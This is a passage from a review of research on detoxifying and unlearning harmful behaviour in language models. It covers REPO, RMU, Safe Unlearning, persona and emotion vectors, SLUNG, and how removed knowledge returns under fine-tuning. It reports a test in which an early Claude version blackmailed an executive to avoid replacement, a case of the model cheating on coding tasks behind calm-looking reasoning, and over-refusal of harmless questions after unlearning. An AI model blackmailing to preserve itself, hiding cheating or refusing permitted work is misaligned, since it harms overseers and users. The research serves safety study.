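| RMU | 0.363 | 0.356 | 41.1% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.332 | 0.412 | 41.8% |

REPO cut toxicity by more than half in both models without lowering the MMLU score. DPO did almost as well, and REPO's bigger advantage over DPO is that its effect is harder to undo. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. In GPT-2 Small, REPO raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 28.0 to 28.2, according to the paper's tables, but raised it from 18 to 71 on toxic continuations, so the model became worse at predicting toxic text in particular.

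RMU reduced toxicity here by about a quarter to a third, but it did so by making the model's output after toxic prompts mostly unintelligible. In GPT-2 Small, its perplexity on toxic continuations was about 2,080. RMU had the same effect on answers to virology questions in the earlier experiments.

REPO's changes were also more local than those of the other methods. On a sample toxic text, they were concentrated in the later layers and almost entirely at the toxic words. When Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues gave the discriminator averages over several tokens instead of individual tokens, the changes spread to other words and the trade-off between toxicity and general ability got worse. The method's precision therefore seems to come from comparing individual tokens.

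Using a discriminator that can detect nonlinear patterns also helped. GPT-2 Small's toxicity fell from 0.51 to 0.24 with a linear discriminator and to 0.19 with a two-layer network. Evidently, the linear discriminator could not detect some of the information about toxicity.

These are small models without safety training, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. Gemma 2B scores only 17 points above guessing on MMLU, which leaves little room to detect a loss. The researchers chose small models so they could examine every layer, and they expect the method to scale.

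### What a single toxicity score hides

Neither study reports separate results for threats, insults and attacks on people's identity. This is a serious gap because an average can improve greatly while threats stay the same. Suppose a model writes 95 insults and 5 threats in a test. A method that cuts the insults to 35 but removes none of the threats would still reduce toxic output by 60%.

The training data makes this a real possibility, because a program generated REPO's toxic continuations by steering a model towards text that a toxicity classifier scores as toxic. That text is likely to be crude language, and veiled threats would be rare in it. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues defend the artificial pairs because they differ in toxicity and little else, and note that the method also works on prompts that weren't written for it. This answers the concern about overfitting, but the method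 could still miss veiled threats.

The opposite error is to remove harmless language that resembles abuse. A friend's affectionate swearing, a slur that a victim quotes in a complaint and the dialogue of a crime novel all contain words that a toxicity classifier flags. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found that the detoxification methods of the time made models worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups. They traced the damage to toxicity datasets that wrongly associate such language with abuse.

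The methods have changed since then, but the two 2026 studies do not test whether the problem remains. Both protect the model's general ability using text from Wikipedia, which is written in formal standard English, so the training does nothing specific to preserve dialects or informal speech. The tests have the same bias because they consist of Wikipedia text and exam questions. A model could lose much of its ability to follow a conversation among teenagers without its scores changing.

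### Why forgetting a few harmful answers suppresses many others

Removal can also reach far beyond the examples a developer supplies. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models to forget harmful answers to 100 requests, then tested them on 100 different ones. They describe a ripple effect in which a model that forgets how to steal may also stop explaining how to build a bomb.

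The researchers' own method, Safe Unlearning, lowers the probability of the harmful answers, trains the model to refuse the requests, and preserves its answers in 1,000 ordinary conversations. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to the new requests when the researchers added jailbreak prompts written by people, and how often the models refused 250 harmless questions designed to sound harmful. All figures are percentages.

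| Model | Method | Harmful answers, new requests | Harmless questions refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 74.2 | 2.8 | 59.7 |
| | Refusal training | 27.3 | 5.6 | 59.4 |
| | RMU | 14.6 | 2.0 | 58.1 |
| | Circuit Breakers | 7.4 | 10.0 | 59.7 |
| | Safe Unlearning | 1.7 | 7.2 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 67.8 | 4.0 | 67.8 |
| | Refusal training | 54.3 | 4.4 | 67.7 |
| | RMU | 0.5 | 11.6 | 66.6 |
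| | Circuit Breakers | 3.9 | 5.2 | 68.1 |
| | Safe Unlearning | 0.8 | 29.6 | 67.4 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the ripple effect to how the model represents harmful answers. They plotted the last-layer activations of many answers and found that the harmful ones formed one group and the harmless ones another. Jailbreaks disguise a request, so the activations for the request vary widely, but an answer that explains how to make a bomb is about bombs however the request was worded. Training that acts on the answers therefore also protects against jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

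Harmful answers also have parts in common. Advice on buying a gun illegally and on getting a bomb through an airport may both recommend a false identity document, and many harmful answers open with a phrase like "Here's a plan". Safe Unlearning suppressed such shared parts, as well as some new words. In an answer about hiring a hitman, which was not in the training data, the probability of "criminal" fell from 0.51 to about 0.00004. The suppression depended on context, since the probability of opening with "Here" stayed at 0.93 in an answer about business etiquette in Japan.

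Because of the clustering, developers don't have to list every harmful answer, which would be impossible for threats. But they also don't fully choose what they remove, because the training acts on a region of the model's activations and may affect whatever else lies there.

Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions about subjects close to the forgotten answers, such as how cash machines work and what people legally use a VPN for. The treated Llama still gave useful answers to 97% of them, and Mistral to 99%. But the same Llama refused 74 of the 250 harmless questions with alarming wording, up from 10 before treatment. Both results would make sense if the model kept the knowledge but became quicker to mistake harmless questions for harmful ones. Circuit Breakers suppressed nearly as many harmful answers in Llama and hardly increased refusals, so the ripple effect does not have to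 cause over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues note that adding harmless questions with alarming wording to the training data also greatly reduces over-refusal.

The comparison leaves out the texts that matter most for cruelty, such as a villain's monologue, a sample phishing email for a staff course or an explanation of how blackmailers pressure people. The harmless answers in the plot were all answers to harmless questions, so the plot doesn't show whether these texts would fall in the harmful group, the harmless group or between them. It also reduces thousands of dimensions to two, which can make groups look more separate than they are.

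The ripple effect may also fail to reach cruelty. Zhang and colleagues attacked the treated Llama with 15 questions from each of 16 risk categories, and it still gave harmful answers in several, including hate and toxicity, discrimination, and harm to children. In the main tests too, the requests that got harmful answers were often open-ended, such as one to argue that disabled people are a burden on the economy. The researchers suggest that bomb-making depends on a fairly definite set of steps, whereas people can make up arguments like that in countless ways. The harmful group may largely consist of criminal instructions, which have little in common with a cruel remark to a grieving person.

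### Steering away from "evil"

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper, introduced a way to find one automatically from a description of the trait. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, set out the steps. To find the vector for "evil", researchers write five pairs of instructions, one telling the model to be malicious and the other telling it not to be. They ask the model 20 questions under each instruction, which gives 200 answers. They then average the activations over each set and subtract:

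$$v = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T} h(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} h(x), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

T is the set of malicious answers, N is the set of neutral ones, and h(x) is the average activation over an answer x. To steer the model, researchers multiply the vector by α and add it to the model's activations while it writes. A positive α makes the answers more evil, and a negative α makes them less so.

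Izawa and colleagues tested six traits in two models with seven or eight billion weights. Another model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait and how coherent they were. Suppressing a trait worked, but suppressing it too strongly made the answers incoherent. Amplifying a trait made them incoherent sooner. MMLU scores moved by less than half a percent for every trait except a tendency to make things up, even when the model's free writing had become incoherent. An MMLU score is therefore no evidence that suppressing "evil" was harmless, because MMLU is a multiple-choice test and doesn't require the model to write a sensible paragraph.

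Targeting a smaller part of each model reduced the damage. In each of the two models, three attention heads in one layer contributed most to the persona vectors. Steering only these heads gave the best balance of trait control and coherence in 20 of 24 comparisons. Switching them off made one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, much less responsive to instructions to adopt a persona, without lowering its coherence or its MMLU score.

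But the same three heads served all six traits, including humour and passion, so switching them off to remove malice would probably also make the model blander. Steering them with the "evil" vector is more selective, because each trait has its own vector. However, the experiments did not check whether suppressing evil made the model less funny.

*Persona Vectors* also tested adding the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning on data that tends to make a model worse, then leaving it out afterwards. This kept the trait from growing and lowered MMLU scores less than subtracting the vector from the finished model did. It probably works because the vector already supplies the trait, so the weights don't have to change to produce it. The method prevents a model from acquiring a trait during fine-tuning, but doesn't remove cruelty that the model learnt in pretraining.

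Other work on neighbouring traits suggests that the cost depends heavily on the trait and the method:

- *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards compassion, which is close to steering it away from cruelty. One method largely preserved general ability. The same method cost 16 points of MMLU when it steered towards honesty.
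- *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered 11 models along directions for broad moral categories. MMLU fell by at most 2.25 points within the main range of strengths.
- *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) used steering to bring out a wide range of behaviours, and average coherence was 49, compared with about 88 when a prompt asked for the same behaviours.

The 16-point loss came from correcting text that had nothing wrong with it. The method corrects any token whose activation falls on the dishonest side of a boundary between honest and dishonest text, and in this model neutral tokens already fell on that side. Removing cruelty could go wrong in the same way if, say, surgical notes or war reporting fell on the cruel side of the boundary.

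Finding the direction for a trait can be difficult. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, looked for vectors for 53 traits in two open models. The standard method could not produce an "evil" vector for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to answer when its instructions contained the word "evil", leaving no malicious answers to average. A vector taken from a fine-tuned version of the model still brought out the behaviour in the original, so the refusals had prevented the standard method from detecting the disposition but had not removed it.

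### Threats that do not come from cruelty

A model may also threaten people for reasons that have little to do with cruelty. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, averaged its activations over those stories, and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed directions prominent in emotionally neutral text, which should make the results more specific to emotion. They stress that these patterns don't imply that the model feels anything.

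Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes a test in which the model, working as a company's email assistant, learns from emails that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it.

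Anger had a less regular effect. A moderate amount increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, perhaps because nervousness had been restraining the model. A developer who erased malice but not desperation might therefore still have a model that makes threats, and also removing unpleasant emotions such as nervousness might make threats more likely.

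Anthropic also warns that training a model not to express emotions may leave the representations in place and teach the model to conceal them. In a test with programming tasks that had no honest solution, steering the model with the "desperate" vector made it cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning looked calm and methodical.

Erasing a direction that sounds malicious might weaken a model's aversion to some harmful tasks. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model choose between pairs of activities, some appealing and some repugnant, such as helping to defraud elderly people. The "hostile" vector was most active for activities the model tended to reject, and its activity had a correlation of −0.74 with the model's preference. Adding the vector to the description of an activity made the model choose that activity less often. The researchers did not test whether erasing the vector would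 weaken the model's aversion.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for help increasing engagement among young, low-income customers who spend a lot. The "angry" vector activates while the model identifies the request as harmful.

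## Does a model that no longer produces malice still recognise and predict it?

A model can learn to recognise malice without learning to produce it, at least when the model is small and the malice is toxic language. Safety-trained chat models portray villains less faithfully than heroes, but nobody has shown that safety training causes the difference. A limited search found no tests of whether models can still predict what a malicious agent will do after unlearning, detoxification or the suppression of a trait.

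In the extortion example, a model recognises the threat if it correctly labels the email about "a shame". It portrays the extortionist if it plays his part in a staff exercise, and it predicts his behaviour if it can tell the owner what he will do after the company pays half.

### What filtering toxic text does to recognition

A model that never reads abuse may not learn to recognise it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested this by training models with 1.5 billion weights from scratch on filtered web text. Their filter used Perspective API, a classifier that scores text for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. They measured how much toxic text each model wrote, then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and tested how well it identified toxic text in four test sets. The last column shows results for the fourth round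 of DynaHate, a set of adversarial hate speech examples, on which the models did worst.

| Share of text kept | Toxic output | Toxicity identification | DynaHate, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | – | 84.2 |
| 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | 83.9 |
| 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | 82.8 |
| 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | 81.9 |
| 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | 75.6 |
| 92%, dropping the least toxic text instead | +15.6% | +1.4% | 85.7 |

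Stricter filtering made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at identifying it. Dropping a quarter of the training text cut toxic output by about a third and identification by less than 2%. The strictest filter lowered scores by less than a point on ToxiGen, another test of hate speech, but by almost nine points on the last round of DynaHate.

These figures may understate the loss, because every model was trained on labelled toxic text before the test. A model deployed without that training might do worse. Having less text to learn from probably doesn't explain the whole loss. When Longpre and colleagues filtered out low-quality text instead, identification improved by 1.8%, even though more than half of the text was removed.

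In a second collection of training text, which included a lot of fiction, books made up about 7% of the material and had the highest toxicity scores of any source. A model trained without the books wrote 6.2% less toxic text and was 1.3% worse at identifying it.

### Whether exposure makes toxicity easier to control

A concept that rarely appears in training may end up sharing its direction in the activations with unrelated concepts, which would make it hard to suppress cleanly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, explored this idea. (They are a different group from the developers of RMU.) They measured the entanglement of a feature i by its largest overlap with any other feature:

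$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here v_i is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. The researchers first trained a toy network that had to fit twelve features into four dimensions, so some overlap was unavoidable. Features that were rare in the training data overlapped more than the rest. As they became more common, their entanglement fell towards about 0.8, the level of the others.

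They then trained models with about a billion weights on 20 billion tokens of clean web text, adding different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it detected toxicity in ToxiGen. They also trained linear classifiers to detect toxicity from the activations of single attention heads. The average accuracy of these classifiers was only about one percentage point higher with the largest amount of 4chan text than with none, but more of them were highly accurate.

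Li and colleagues then tested whether better recognition made toxicity easier to suppress. They steered the models away from toxicity during generation by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads. Both toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher loss on ordinary web text means more damage to general ability.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on web text |
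|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% from 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan data was the more toxic of the two. Weak steering made it the less toxic one on both tests. Its advantage is less clear with stronger steering. At nearly the same loss (2.85 and 2.88), the 4chan model was much less toxic than the other on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Toxicity after steering also rose again when the share of 4chan data went above 10%.

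Li and colleagues tested detection only before steering, so their results don't show whether a steered model still recognises abuse. There is some reason to expect that the information survives. Steering adds the same vector αv to every activation h, so at the first layer it affects, a linear classifier's score becomes

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + \alpha\, w \cdot v$$

Every text's score moves by the same amount, so toxic texts still score higher than harmless ones and an engineer only has to adjust the threshold. LEACE, by contrast, gives both groups the same average score.

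But the model's own later layers don't get an adjusted threshold. They process the shifted activations with their old weights, so they may represent an insult as milder than it is. This could partly explain why Zephyr's recognition of negative passages fell by almost half after Dang and colleagues trained it to shift its activations on hazardous texts towards positive sentiment. A developer might avoid the problem by steering a model only while it generates text, not while it processes input.

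### Learning from toxic text without learning to write it

Wang and colleagues, who had a model read toxic words without learning to predict them, call their method SLUNG, short for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. A classifier labels each token x_i as risky (l_i = 1) or harmless (l_i = 0), and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i}\big[\,l_i\, f(x_i) + (1-l_i)\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\,\big]$$

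where p is the probability that the model gives to the token after reading everything before it. For harmless tokens this is ordinary training. For risky tokens there are two versions. The masked version sets f to 0, so the model gains nothing by predicting an insult and loses nothing by failing to. The unlikelihood version uses f = log(1 − p), which penalises the model for giving the insult a high probability.

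Suppose a post quotes an insult and continues "so I blocked him". To predict "blocked", the model has to use its activations for the insult, and training adjusts those activations to improve that prediction. The model therefore learns how people react to abuse without being trained to produce it.

Wang and colleagues used OLMo 1B, whose developers had thoroughly filtered its training text for toxicity. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining and replaced about 5% of them with Reddit documents. About 34 million of the added tokens were in sentences that the classifier labelled definitely toxic, and another 81 million were in possibly toxic ones. The masked version treated both groups as risky, whereas the unlikelihood version penalised only the first.

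The researchers measured how toxic each model's continuations of 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts were. To measure recognition, they trained a linear classifier on the model's last-layer activations for 8,000 online comments and tested it on 2,000 others. They give the scores only in a chart, but the ranking is clear. Ordinary training on the Reddit documents made the model better than the original OLMo at recognising toxicity but also much more toxic. Both versions of SLUNG recognised toxicity better than the ordinarily trained model and produced less of it.

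A control model trained only on the harmless Reddit sentences did not get better at recognising toxicity. Getting used to how people write on Reddit is therefore not enough, and a model has to read the abuse itself to improve. SLUNG's advantage also survived further fine-tuning on 150,000 instruction-following examples.

The masked version was not measurably worse at predicting harmless text, but the unlikelihood version was slightly worse. Its perplexity on harmless Reddit posts was 17.9, compared with 17.1 for the masked version and 17.4 after ordinary training. All the models predicted the original training text equally well. Penalising toxic words apparently made the model slightly worse at informal writing in general.

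A classifier's success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model can use it in an answer. A second experiment comes closer to showing this. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as the risky tokens.

| Training | Answers that name an author | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
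| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model mostly copied names from the questions. The models trained with SLUNG could answer questions about people they almost never named, but they gave fewer fully correct answers than models given ordinary training, so they lost some knowledge along with the names.

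SLUNG relies on a classifier to flag risky text. The classifier would probably miss a polite threat, so SLUNG would train the model to write it, as it does with ordinary text.

### Playing a villain

*Too Good to be Bad* tested portrayal with 800 fictional characters, 200 on each of four moral levels. The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and described the character and the scene. Another language model then listed everything that was out of character and graded each lapse from 1 to 5. The score was

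$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where D is the sum of the grades, D_m is the worst single grade and T is the number of times the character speaks. These are the averages over all the chat models tested:

| Moral level | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | – | 3.14 |
| Egoists | – | 2.71 |
| Villains | Joffrey Baratheon in *Game of Thrones* | 2.62 |

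Most of the drop comes between flawed people and egoists, so selfishness accounts for most of the difficulty and outright malice adds little. The penalties also suggest that deceit is harder for these models than cruelty. Among the villains, hypocritical, deceitful and selfish characters received the largest average penalties, from 3.52 to 3.55, compared with 3.33 for cruel ones. Some openly vicious characters were easy, such as the violent and impulsive Francis Begbie in *Trainspotting*, with a penalty of only 1.29.

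In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to get into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, had her insult the rival until he threatened her with violence. GLM-4.6, which had the best villain score, wrote a wary conversation full of hints. An extortionist who pretends to be sympathetic is closer to the queen than to Begbie, so these models probably play that kind of character badly.

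*Too Good to be Bad* attributes models' poor performance on villains to safety training, noting that Claude Opus 4.1 was near the top of a popular ranking of chat models but came 16th of 18 on villains. This is suggestive, but the study did not compare any model before and after safety training, and none of the models had undergone unlearning. Models may instead do poorly because they have fewer villains to learn from, as villains made up only 2.6% of the characters in the full dataset. Loyal heroes also received about the same average penalty as manipulative egoists (3.43 and 3.42), which safety training does not easily explain. The judge was also a language model, and if safety training does weaken a model's grasp of malice, the judge may have the same problem. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may rank differently.

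A model's poor portrayal of malicious characters also reveals little about whether it recognises malice, since safety training is supposed to make it reluctant to write malicious words, whether or not it understands them.

### Predicting what a malicious agent will do

Detoxification clearly makes a model worse at predicting toxic text in the narrow sense of guessing the next word. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's perplexity on toxic continuations rose after REPO, which means, roughly, that the probability it gave the right next token fell from 1 in 18 to 1 in 71.

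The company's owner instead needs a judgement, such as whether the extortionist will publish the records if the company pays half. The REPO experiment does not test whether a model can still work out what the extortionist wants and what he would lose by publishing. SLUNG might preserve some of this ability, since it trains a model on what comes after the abuse, but Wang and colleagues did not test this either.

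The most relevant experiments with agents measure how well they resist malicious people. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), safety training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 0.9 to 99.2 on the researchers' own test of malicious requests, and from 15.3 to 69.9 on a test called ASB. Training a model to behave well can therefore make it much better at responding to malice, but a model can refuse a malicious request without being able to predict what the person will try next.

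*CONSCIENTIA* (2026) comes a little closer to testing prediction. It simulates agents in New York City, some of whom try to steer others towards billboards. Agents trained to resist this rejected more than 90% of direct attempts, but had more trouble when the manipulation was part of a plausible conversation and took effect only later. Extortion often works like that, and resisting it requires seeing where a reasonable-sounding offer is leading. However, nothing had been removed from these agents, so their mistakes are not evidence about the effects of removal.

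If a detoxified model misjudges an extortionist, that may not be evidence of a special weakness with malice, because the model may have misjudged him before the treatment too. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima, 2025) found that open models had become better at reading comprehension without a comparable improvement in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. A fair test would compare the same model's predictions before and after detoxification, for honest negotiators as well as extortionists. If the model got worse at predicting both, it would have lost some general ability rather than its understanding of malice.

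### How much the skills share

Filtering reduced models' ability both to produce malice and to understand it. This could be because a model uses the same machinery for both, or merely because it has to learn both from the same texts. SLUNG used the same texts as ordinary training and changed only what the model had to predict, and the model learned to understand toxic language without learning to produce it. So for toxic language in a small model, the second explanation fits better.

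Whether a trained model can be stopped from producing malice without losing the ability to recognise it probably depends on the method. According to Atil and colleagues, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO leaves the directions that promote toxic words in place. The model learns many small shifts in its activations that avoid triggering those directions. There is no obvious reason for such a method to harm recognition, but it also leaves much of the model's ability to write toxic text intact.

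REPO makes a deeper change to the model and is more likely to do harm, because it hides the difference between toxic and harmless tokens in the last layer. Wang and colleagues measured recognition with a classifier that reads the same layer, so if REPO worked perfectly, their measure might well show a complete loss of recognition. The earlier layers could still carry the information, because REPO changes them much less. Researchers could check this with fairly little compute by training the same kind of classifier on every layer of a model before and after REPO.

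## How easily does the removed material come back?

After most unlearning methods, a modest amount of further training restores much of what the model seemed to have lost. Researchers call this relearning. It matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the published weights and train them further, and the developer can't recall the copies. It also matters when a company keeps the weights private but lets customers fine-tune the model. Removal lasts longer when developers keep the knowledge out of the model during training, and a few newer unlearning methods are also fairly resistant to relearning.

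Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that further training could restore knowledge their own method had removed. After removing hazardous knowledge from Mistral 7B, they trained the model on the cybersecurity forget set until its loss stopped falling, and its score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions recovered. Their appendix presents this as a test of RMU, but according to a note under the chart, the results come from the first release, when the method was still CUT. They concluded that their method, designed for companies that keep their weights private, does not reduce the risk from models with public weights.

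The experiment doesn't show whether the knowledge had remained in the model. The forget set is full of detailed material on hacking, so a model with no prior knowledge of hacking would have learnt something from it too.

### Relearning compared with learning for the first time

Someone who spoke French as a child and has forgotten it usually relearns it faster than a beginner learns it, which is evidence that some of it remained. Researchers can test a model in the same way if they have a comparable model that never learned the removed material.

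Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, turn this into a condition. Let M_U be the unlearned model and M_R a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Both then receive the same further training on some data D. The unlearning was thorough if

$$\text{Acc}_F(M_U \text{ after } D) \le \text{Acc}_F(M_R \text{ after } D)$$

where Acc_F is accuracy on the part of the forget set that is not in D. Leaving out the items in D matters because any model can learn what it has just been shown.

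Retraining a large language model from scratch is too expensive for this test, so Siddiqui and colleagues used small image classifiers. The forget set was 500 photographs of aeroplanes. They picked unusual ones because a classifier recognises an ordinary aeroplane even if it hasn't seen that photograph. The further training used only photographs from the retain set.

| Model | Accuracy on the forget set | After further training |
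|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch without the forget set | Just under 50% | Almost the same |
| Unlearned with SCRUB, Circuit Breakers or random labels | Near 50% | Nearly 100% |

Before the further training, the unlearned models looked almost exactly like the one that had never been trained on the photographs. Afterwards they recognised nearly all of the photographs, although the further training had included none of them, so the information must have remained in the weights. Training on harmless text related to the subject can also restore removed knowledge in language models.

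Some recovered answers don't mean that unlearning failed. A language model can infer some answers from the knowledge it was meant to keep, just as the classifier trained from scratch got nearly half of the unusual aeroplanes right. It can also get better at guessing. Sondej and Yang found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions their model answered better after retraining, compared with 14% of the rest. Part of the apparent recovery may therefore be a return of test-taking habits, such as choosing the longest option.

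### Knowledge that other neurons hide

One explanation for easy relearning is that unlearning often adds something to the model that blocks the answer, and leaves the knowledge itself alone. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this inside two models with three billion weights. (The lead author is a different Yang from Sondej's co-author.) For each neuron, by which they mean a single number in an activation, they calculated its influence on the answer to be removed:

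$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P}{\partial h}$$

Here h is the neuron's value, P is the probability the model gives to the answer, and the derivative is the rate at which P changes as h changes. A neuron with a positive score raises P, and one with a negative score lowers it.

An example with invented numbers shows why the sign matters. Suppose the neurons supporting the answer "Paris" have a combined influence of +5, and those opposing it have −1. A method can bring the total from 4 to 0 either by cutting the support to +1 or by leaving the support at +5 and strengthening the opposition to −5. The model stops saying "Paris" in both cases, but in the second, any later training that weakens the opposition lets the answer return.

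Most of the methods that Yang and colleagues tested increased suppression of the knowledge considerably more than they reduced support for it. The researchers call the neurons that newly suppress it spurious unlearning neurons. The scores are approximate, because a derivative describes the effect of a small change and unlearning can change a neuron a lot, but the pattern is what one would expect if the knowledge were hidden.

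Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to an ordinary unlearning loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + \lambda \sum_{i \in N}\ \sum_{(x,y)} \left\| A_i^{\,t-1} - A_i^{\,t} \right\|_2$$

The sums run over the neurons N that currently oppose an answer and over all question-answer pairs (x, y) in the forget set, and t is the training step. The penalty discourages increases in opposition, so the easiest way to lower the unlearning loss is to reduce support.

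The researchers removed facts about celebrities and then retrained each model in three ways: on 10% of the removed facts, on 30% of them, and on harmless data unrelated to them. When the retraining included removed facts, they tested the models on the others. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B, in percent:

| Method | Facts to keep | Removed facts, after 10% | After 30% | After harmless data |
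|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 89.2 | – | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 58.4 | 68.4 | 73.3 | 16.7 |
| GradDiff | 81.0 | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 |
| DPO | 81.5 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 15.3 |
| NPO | 77.6 | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
| RMU | 77.8 | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.3 |
| SSIUU | 84.7 | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 |

Every treated model scored 0% on the removed facts before the retraining. Retraining undid most of RMU's effect. The removed facts returned least with SSIUU in all three tests on both models. With the second model, Qwen 2.5 3B, the figures for SSIUU were 4.8%, 29.4% and 13.0%.

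The scores of 13 to 19% may not mean that any knowledge returned. Random guessing gets about 33% on this test, so the zeros probably come from counting only questions that each model had answered wrongly. If so, a model that had lost the facts completely could still get some of these questions right later by luck. The test sets also seem to have been small, since Qwen's unrounded first figure, 4.76%, equals one question in 21. Neither point affects the scores above 60%. But the experiment has no "beginner" to compare with, and it would be hard to find one for facts about celebrities.

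### Weights that barely move

The image experiments suggest a second explanation. Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far unlearning moved each model's weights. SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random labels, the methods whose effects vanished, had moved them only a little. Methods that moved the weights further generally resisted relearning better.

They also mixed the weights of the original model θ_P with those of the treated model θ_U:

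$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_P + \lambda\,\theta_U$$

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture changes gradually from the original model to the second model. The mixtures in between performed badly when the second model had been trained from scratch without the forget set, but they all performed well when it had been treated with SCRUB. Further training can therefore probably move the SCRUB-treated model back towards the original. Of the two measures, distance more reliably predicted whether the forgotten photographs would return.

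Small changes to the weights during unlearning may also explain why rounding a language model's weights, as people often do to save memory, can restore removed knowledge. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5 at one decimal place, so the change is lost. Siddiqui and colleagues consider this the most likely explanation, though rounding their own image models did not restore anything.

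Removing a few selected neurons doesn't reliably prevent relearning either. Sondej and Yang cite a 2024 study by Lo, Cohen and Barez, which found that a model whose neurons for a concept have been removed can quickly relearn the concept by reusing neurons with a similar meaning.

### Pushing the weights away

If small movements are the problem, an obvious countermeasure is to force large ones. Weight divergence regularization does this by training on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights:

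$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \beta\,\|\theta - \theta_P\|_2$$

The number β sets how strongly the method pushes.

In the image experiments, this method made the models much more resistant to relearning than any of the existing methods did. It also helped when applied after SCRUB or Circuit Breakers. Adding random noise to every weight and then repairing the model by training on the retain set was even simpler and worked about as well.

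A more elaborate method, called TAR, did worse. It simulates an attacker's retraining while it builds the safeguard. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced the method and claimed that its safeguards for language models survive thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Siddiqui and colleagues found that TAR added no resistance to their image classifiers. That could be because they had to adapt it to images, but O'Brien and colleagues decided not to use TAR for language models because two earlier studies had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and made the models less fluent.

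*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes the idea of adding noise further. Its method repeatedly blends a model's weights with new random ones, like those of an untrained network. If each step replaced a tenth of every weight, ten steps would leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original. The aim is to return the model to a state from which it learns slowly. The paper describes this state by its high condition number, which means that the loss is very sensitive to weight changes in some directions and hardly sensitive in others, so training has to take small steps.

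Random noise damages all of a model's knowledge, so training on the retain set has to restore whatever is worth keeping. This is easier for a classifier that sorts photographs into ten groups than for a language model with knowledge of virology, tax law and Portuguese.

### Whether durable removal costs more

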